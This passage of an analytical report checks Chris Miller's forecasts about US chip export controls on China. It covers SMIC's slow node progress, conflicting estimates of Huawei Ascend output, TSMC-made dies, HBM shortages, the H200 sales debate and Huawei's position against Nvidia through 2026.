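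In December 2022, Miller told Kuo that the controls would be "fairly effective at dramatically slowing" China's progress towards leading-edge logic chips. SMIC's pace has borne out that forecast. TSMC took two years to get from 7 nm to 5 nm, while SMIC has been making 7 nm chips for at least four years and has not reached 5 nm. In the 27 months between N+2 and N+3, SMIC reduced both the height of its basic circuit cells and the spacing of their gates by 9.5%, making each cell about 18% smaller. The October 2022 controls explain only part of this slow progress, because the most important machine SMIC lacks is EUV, which the Dutch had been withholding since 2019.

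SemiAnalysis forecast a true 5 nm chip by a date that is now only weeks away. Patel and colleagues had expected the process called N+3 to exceed 130 million transistors per square millimetre. N+3 arrived when they expected but did not reach the predicted density.

### Five or six years and three doublings

Miller estimated the gap again in December 2024, in an interview with Agrawal (2024) for *Foreign Policy*, *How Trump's Return Will Impact the Chip Wars*. Huawei had just released a new phone with a chip that SMIC had made using a process TSMC "pioneered around 2018". Miller concluded that SMIC was around five or six years behind. Computing capability doubles roughly every two years, he said, so a company six years behind is "three doublings behind the cutting edge".

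His dates were right. The phone's Kirin 9020 used N+2, the same process as the Mate 60 Pro's chip, and 2018 was six years earlier. But he was now measuring the lag by the age of TSMC's matching process, whereas in the *Financial Times* he had compared when TSMC and SMIC introduced their versions. The number had grown because SMIC had gone a year without moving to a more advanced process. He was still saying five to six years in July 2025, with the qualification "at quality and at scale", according to TBPN Digest's *Chip War author Chris Miller* (2025). This is an automated summary of an interview, so it is weak evidence of his wording.

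Other estimates from 2024 varied widely. A research company that had taken apart a Huawei phone put China only three years behind TSMC. Taiwan's science minister, Wu Cheng-wen, told legislators that the gap was at least ten years, according to Taiwan News. American Affairs' *The Evolution of China’s Semiconductor Industry under U.S. Export Controls* warned that the three-year estimates could be misleading and that reliable information was getting harder to find. Miller's figure is the easiest to defend because anyone can check the two dates it is based on.

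Press coverage of the interview added a much less reliable figure. Taiwan News, citing Taiwan's Central News Agency, wrote that Miller had taken the phone apart himself and found that its chip delivered about a third of TSMC's computing power. Neither claim appears in *Foreign Policy*'s transcript, where he only calls the new phone a useful piece of data. The figure of a third also contradicts his own arithmetic. Three doublings multiply capability by eight, which would leave the chip with an eighth of TSMC's computing power, and even a five-year gap would leave it with less than a fifth. Most likely someone turned "three doublings" into "a third" while summarising or translating. *Foreign Policy* condensed the transcript, so he could have said it in a part that was cut, but this evidence is too weak to attribute the figure to him.

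Miller's factor of eight is calculated from three doublings under Moore's Law, not measured. Moore's Law describes how many transistors fit on a chip, and speed has grown more slowly than that for many years. Ahmad and Wagner compared the newer Kirin 9030 Pro with the best phone chips of its generation and found that the competing chips' graphics were 2.4 to 3.2 times as fast, depending on the test. The misquotation happens to be closer to that result than Miller's figure is. The gap in efficiency is wider. One of Apple's low-power cores outperforms Huawei's fastest core by 20% while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5.

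## Huawei's AI chips and Miller's assessment of 2025

Miller gave his fullest assessment of the controls in *How US Export Controls Have (and Haven't) Curbed Chinese AI*, an article he wrote for AI Frontiers in July 2025. He concluded that restrictions on chipmaking tools had greatly slowed China's chip industry, but that restrictions on AI chips had not seriously slowed the development of Chinese AI models, though they might have made it harder to serve those models to large numbers of users. He also wrote that Chinese companies did almost no business supplying AI data centres abroad, because Huawei could not get enough chips.

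Miller reached the same conclusion about tools that he had given Kuo in December 2022, but with more evidence. He had also told her that the controls would be "partially effective" at keeping advanced AI chips out of China, which fits the large-scale smuggling he described in 2025. He seems to have changed his mind about the consequences. He introduced his finding on Chinese models with "perhaps surprisingly", so he had probably expected the controls to hurt them more. He acknowledged that the rules still let some foreign tools into the factories making Huawei's AI chips, whereas in 2022 he had seen "no point in buying half a production line". His finding about business abroad was new.

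Miller now dated the start of the controls to 2018, so they included the withholding of EUV machines. This makes the controls' success easier to show, but the article becomes weaker evidence about the October 2022 rules.

### The figure of 200,000 chips

Miller called China a "marginal producer" of AI chips, citing testimony by the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that Huawei would make only 200,000 in 2025. Lutnick's actual testimony was less definite. At the Senate hearing on 4 June, Senator Coons mentioned a press report that China was making fewer than 400,000 advanced chips, and Lutnick replied that it was "probably closer to 200,000", without naming Huawei (Rev, *Lutnick Testifies on Budget Request*).

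Eight days later, Lutnick's under secretary, Jeffrey Kessler, gave a firmer figure. Zafar reports in *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* that Kessler put Huawei's Ascend capacity for the year "at or below 200,000" and warned Congress not to take too much comfort from it. Miller's number was therefore official, but he made Lutnick's rough answer sound like a firm estimate of Huawei's output.

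Independent estimates are much higher than the official number. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, called it "significantly off the mark". In a 2026 study of Huawei's prospects, the research group Epoch AI reached a total similar to theirs. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026* reports that Bloomberg's sources gave a lower figure for the 910C, Huawei's best AI chip of 2025.

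| Estimate | Chips covered | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kessler | All Ascends | at most 200,000 | none given |
| Bloomberg, via IEEE ComSoc | 910C only | about 300,000 | about 600,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | All Ascends | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 with Chinese HBM alone |
| Epoch AI | All Ascends | 800,000 | 1.5 million |

The disagreement may be partly about whether to count chips built around dies from TSMC. A die is the bare piece of silicon that does the computing, and an Ascend 910B contains one while a 910C contains two. In a letter to Lutnick, the House Select Committee on the CCP (2025) described the 200,000 as what Huawei could "indigenously manufacture", which would exclude chips with TSMC dies.

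Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei had more than 2.9 million TSMC-made dies. By their count, the Ascend chips shipped in 2024 and 2025 contained roughly 2 million dies in total, so the TSMC stock could have supplied all of them.

An output of 200,000 from SMIC alone is also plausible. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* cites industry sources who said in early 2025 that only about 16 of the 80 dies on each SMIC wafer worked fully, a yield of 20%. About a quarter of 910Cs then failed in packaging, when the dies and memory are joined. At those rates, making 200,000 working 910Cs would take about 2,800 wafers a month, a seventh of SMIC's 7 nm capacity at the time.

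The *Financial Times* reported a yield of 40%, which CSIS's sources disputed. The 910B's die measures 666 square millimetres, nearly five times the area of Huawei's 2024 phone processor. SemiAnalysis heard in 2023 of a defect rate of 0.14 per square centimetre, at which the simple yield model gives a yield of 39% for a die that size. In the same model, a yield of 20% implies about 0.24 defects per square centimetre.

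Patel and colleagues thought SMIC could make far more Ascend dies than the official figure implies, so counting dies differently does not fully explain the gap between the estimates. Miller's conclusion is still better supported than his figure of 200,000 chips. He contrasted that figure with the roughly one million Nvidia chips that China legally imported in 2024, and an output of 800,000 would nearly have matched those imports. But Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 4.5 million chips in 2025, and TSMC had probably made most of the silicon in Huawei's chips.

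### The dies from TSMC

Miller wrote that a shell company had illegally obtained over 2 million chips from TSMC for Huawei, making it a bigger supplier than any Chinese factory. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025) names TSMC's customer as Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and puts the number at nearly 3 million. The chips ordered matched a die found in Huawei's Ascend 910B. Sophgo denied doing business with Huawei. "Shell company" is a loose description of Sophgo, since it designed its own chips.

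The two million chips Miller referred to were dies. Each 910C uses two dies, so two million would make at most a million 910Cs, or about 750,000 after the packaging losses that CSIS reports. Even 750,000 is several times the official estimate of Huawei's output for 2025.

In mid-2023 Miller predicted that shell companies would turn enforcement into a game of whack-a-mole, and later reports bore this out. CSIS's sources described two Chinese companies that bought American tools for making older kinds of chips, then sold them to SMIC's 7 nm factory. Patel and colleagues described suppliers attaching HBM to non-functional chips to get it into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the controls, had fewer than 600 employees to cover every kind of export to every country.

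If anything, "whack-a-mole" overstates how well enforcement worked, since Huawei got millions of dies before anyone stopped the orders. In January 2025, Washington restricted which designers could order advanced chips from foundries like TSMC. That September, Patel and colleagues still believed Huawei was getting networking chips and server processors from TSMC through intermediaries.

### The shortage of memory

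Huawei also needs HBM to go with the dies. Miller noted in July 2025 that Huawei was buying or smuggling most of its HBM from abroad. Two months later, Patel and colleagues thought memory had become the main limit on production. They estimated that China had obtained 13 million stacks of HBM, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. Samsung had shipped 7 million of these stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement of the December 2024 restrictions.

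They expected this stock to run out and China's main memory maker, CXMT, to produce only about 2 million HBM stacks in 2026. Huawei's output would fall unless it found more foreign HBM. They considered slower memory unsuitable for the leading models.

Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 suggests that they were about right on Chinese HBM but underestimated Huawei's willingness to do without it. Of the 1.5 million Ascends, only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. Another 510,000 use smuggled HBM or the remaining old stock. The other 750,000 are a new model, the 950PR, whose memory Epoch AI thinks is closer to the kind in phones and laptops. Huawei calls this memory in-house HBM, according to TrendForce's *Huawei Debuts Atlas 350 on Ascend 950PR with In-house HBM*.

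The 950PR moves data at 1.6 terabytes a second, half the 910C's rate. Huawei designed it for prefill, when a model reads the user's prompt. This stage takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. Producing the answer depends more on fast memory, so Huawei is saving its scarce HBM for another version, the 950DT.

### SMIC with EUV machines

Miller's claim that the tool controls worked depends on what would have happened without them. In his counterfactual, SMIC gets its first EUV machine in 2019 and then many more, and Beijing pays for a rapid expansion. SMIC becomes a far larger producer of advanced AI chips than Samsung or Intel, second only to TSMC. Western companies invest less because they expect Chinese competition to ruin their profits, as happened with older kinds of chips. CXMT, with better tools, gets closer to making the best HBM.

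Some evidence supports the beginning of this story. Sources told CSIS that ASML was ready to ship EUV machines to China in early 2020 and that SMIC planned to develop its process with European laboratories. Huawei also had a competitive chip to make. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, the former US official Chris McGuire says that in 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the world's most powerful AI chip.

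The later steps are much less certain. Intel and Samsung both have EUV machines and still trail TSMC, so SMIC could have struggled even with the machines. CSIS also reports that by late 2024 SMIC's 7 nm output was limited by a shortage of American tools for etching, depositing and inspecting layers, not by lithography. EUV machines could not have replaced those tools.

The outcome also depends on which controls the counterfactual removes. TSMC made Huawei's AI chips until Washington cut Huawei off in 2020. If Washington had restricted nothing, Huawei could have stayed with TSMC, and SMIC would have lacked its most important customer for advanced chips. SMIC would most plausibly have become second to TSMC if Washington had cut off Huawei but let SMIC buy EUV machines. No Chinese foundry ever had these machines, so nobody can compare SMIC's record with that of a similar company that did. Miller's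 counterfactual is a reasonable argument that the controls had a large effect, but it cannot measure that effect.

### Chinese models under the controls

Miller based his finding about models on benchmarks, where Chinese and American models were "fairly evenly matched". He noted that the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had restricted access to its R1 model, which had drawn worldwide attention in January 2025, presumably because it lacked chips. But he also cited press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips might be idle, so a shortage was not the only problem.

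The finding is weak evidence of what effective chip controls would have done. For a year after the October 2022 rules, Nvidia could still sell China the H800, a version of its H100 that exchanged data with other chips more slowly but kept most of its computing power. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on H800s, using 2.8 million hours of chip time. CSIS therefore attributed much of DeepSeek's success to the flaws in the first round of controls.

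Chinese laboratories have also had other ways around the shortage. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, lists smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented in nearby countries, and training on the outputs of American models. Huawei's chips have been less help. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascend chips with Huawei's engineers on hand, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia.

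Miller thought the gap in models could widen within a year or two, though the recent trend pointed the other way. It had not widened much by November 2026, when Parekh put the American lead at three to six months. But that month the US government and American labs moved to close all three routes Parekh lists, and he shows the lead growing to nine months as they do. Miller's finding has held so far, partly because the chip controls leaked.

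### Beijing's pressure to buy Chinese chips

Miller also suggested in mid-2023 that Beijing might push companies to buy inferior domestic chips. Beijing did so, most clearly when Washington relaxed its export rules. In the summer of 2025 the Trump administration let Nvidia resume sales of the H20, a weakened chip made for China, in return for 15% of the revenue. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying it. In December Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip, for a 25% share.

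In January 2026 Chinese officials reportedly asked technology companies to halt H200 orders (Fortune's *China reportedly tells tech firms to pause Nvidia H200 orders*, 2026). An American official testified that Nvidia had sold none to China by late February (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). Lutnick said in May that Beijing was holding up the purchases to keep investment at home, and Kessler said in July that "very few" H200s had reached China (The Next Web's *Nvidia’s H200 finally reaches Chinese buyers, though maybe not mainland China*).

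Trivium China's *Beijing rations Nvidia H200 chips to its top AI firms* (2026) describes a reported plan to let China's largest AI companies buy fewer than 200,000 H200s, less than half of what they had requested. They could use the chips only to train models and would have to run the finished models on Chinese processors. This suggests that Beijing was protecting the market for Huawei's Ascend chips where they were good enough and allowing imports where they were not.

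Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company's position in China had "dropped to zero", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Huawei's Eric Xu claimed that Ascend was outselling Nvidia in China, according to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026). Both had commercial reasons to say so, since Huang wanted permission to sell in China and Xu wanted customers. Domestic chips have clearly gained a large share of legal sales, but smuggling makes their share of all AI chips in China much harder to establish.

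### The argument over selling H200s

Miller opposed selling H200s to China in December 2025. This was advice, so this report does not rate it as a forecast. His position is consistent with his July article, where he wrote that Chinese companies wanted American chips because SMIC could not make enough. If he is right, each H200 sold to China adds to the country's computing power instead of replacing a Huawei Ascend chip.

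Huang and David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, countered that refusing to sell would hand Huawei the Chinese market, along with the revenue and software developers it needs to compete abroad. Sacks also said in June 2025 that China was three to six months behind in AI (*Huawei's Advanced AI Chip Capacity Assessed at Only 200,000/Year*), and Huang later called it "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking. Lutnick defended the sales more narrowly, telling senators that the United States was not selling its best chips, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lutnick says US isn’t sending China ‘best chips’ despite Chinese demand* (2026).

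Epoch AI's strongest argument is about software. Nvidia's programming tools improved because the best AI companies used them heavily and exposed their faults. Epoch AI thinks Chinese laboratories could do the same for Huawei now that the controls push more of their work onto its Ascend chips, though the laboratories still prefer Nvidia chips when they can get them.

Opponents of the sales had the better argument about quantity. The H200 has the same processing speed as Nvidia's older H100 but more memory. Even 200,000 of them would provide almost a quarter as much computing power as all the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Matt Pottinger, a former deputy national security adviser, told Congress that the sales would "supercharge" China's military modernisation (The Star's *Trump administration faces backlash over Nvidia H200 AI chip sales to China* (2026)). McGuire, who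 had worked on the policy in the Biden administration, calculated that Huawei would need to make about 200 million chips in 2027 to match Nvidia.

Beijing's response weakened the case for selling, because it showed that American permission would not by itself keep Chinese companies buying Nvidia chips. Huang's side can reply that Beijing learned from years of changing restrictions not to depend on American supply. Both points may be true, in which case lifting the restrictions in 2025 came too late to win back the market.

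### Huawei and Nvidia at the end of 2026

Two short headings in Miller's article make broad claims about the competition, that China is "unlikely to catch up" and that there is "no serious challenge" to the United States. Below them, Miller writes more cautiously that China's production is far behind "for now" and that its progress will depend on tools, future controls and Western advances. The second claim describes July 2025 and is not strictly a forecast, but later evidence shows how far it remained true.

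Huawei's current chips remain far behind Nvidia's. Epoch AI finds that the Ascend 950 has about half the processing speed of the H100, which Nvidia first shipped in 2022. On paper, Nvidia's newer B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the Ascend 950. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total expected chip output in 2026 is equivalent to 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Huawei comes closer to Nvidia on some other measures. If a 950DT costs $20,000, as Epoch AI assumes, it offers as much memory speed per dollar as a B300. Huawei's newest design also links 8,192 chips into one system, compared with 72 in Nvidia's standard rack, although distant chips in so large a system communicate more slowly. These strengths make Ascends more useful than their processing speed suggests, but they cannot make up for a 25-fold difference in total output.

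The gap is also likely to grow. Huawei plans to sell its next chip, the Ascend 960, in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). By then Nvidia's best chip should be about 17.5 times as fast as Huawei's. Even in an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Epoch AI projects that Huawei will produce less than a fifth as much computing power in 2030 as Nvidia will in 2028. Miller gave no deadline for catching up, so his forecast can't be settled yet, but the evidence since July 2025 supports it.

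Miller's description of Huawei's sales abroad also still holds. In 2025 he could find only one announced deal, for 3,000 Ascend AI chips in Malaysia, which the Malaysian government retracted. In September 2026 Huawei was still exploring markets such as Malaysia and Egypt. It has few chips to export while Chinese customers want more than it can make.

Miller's description no longer fits China well. He wrote that "even China is still importing US AI chips" and that this gave Washington "outsized leverage". A year later Beijing was turning most of those chips away. Chinese companies still wanted the chips, so China did depend on them, but Washington had less leverage than Miller thought because Beijing was willing to let its companies go without enough of them.
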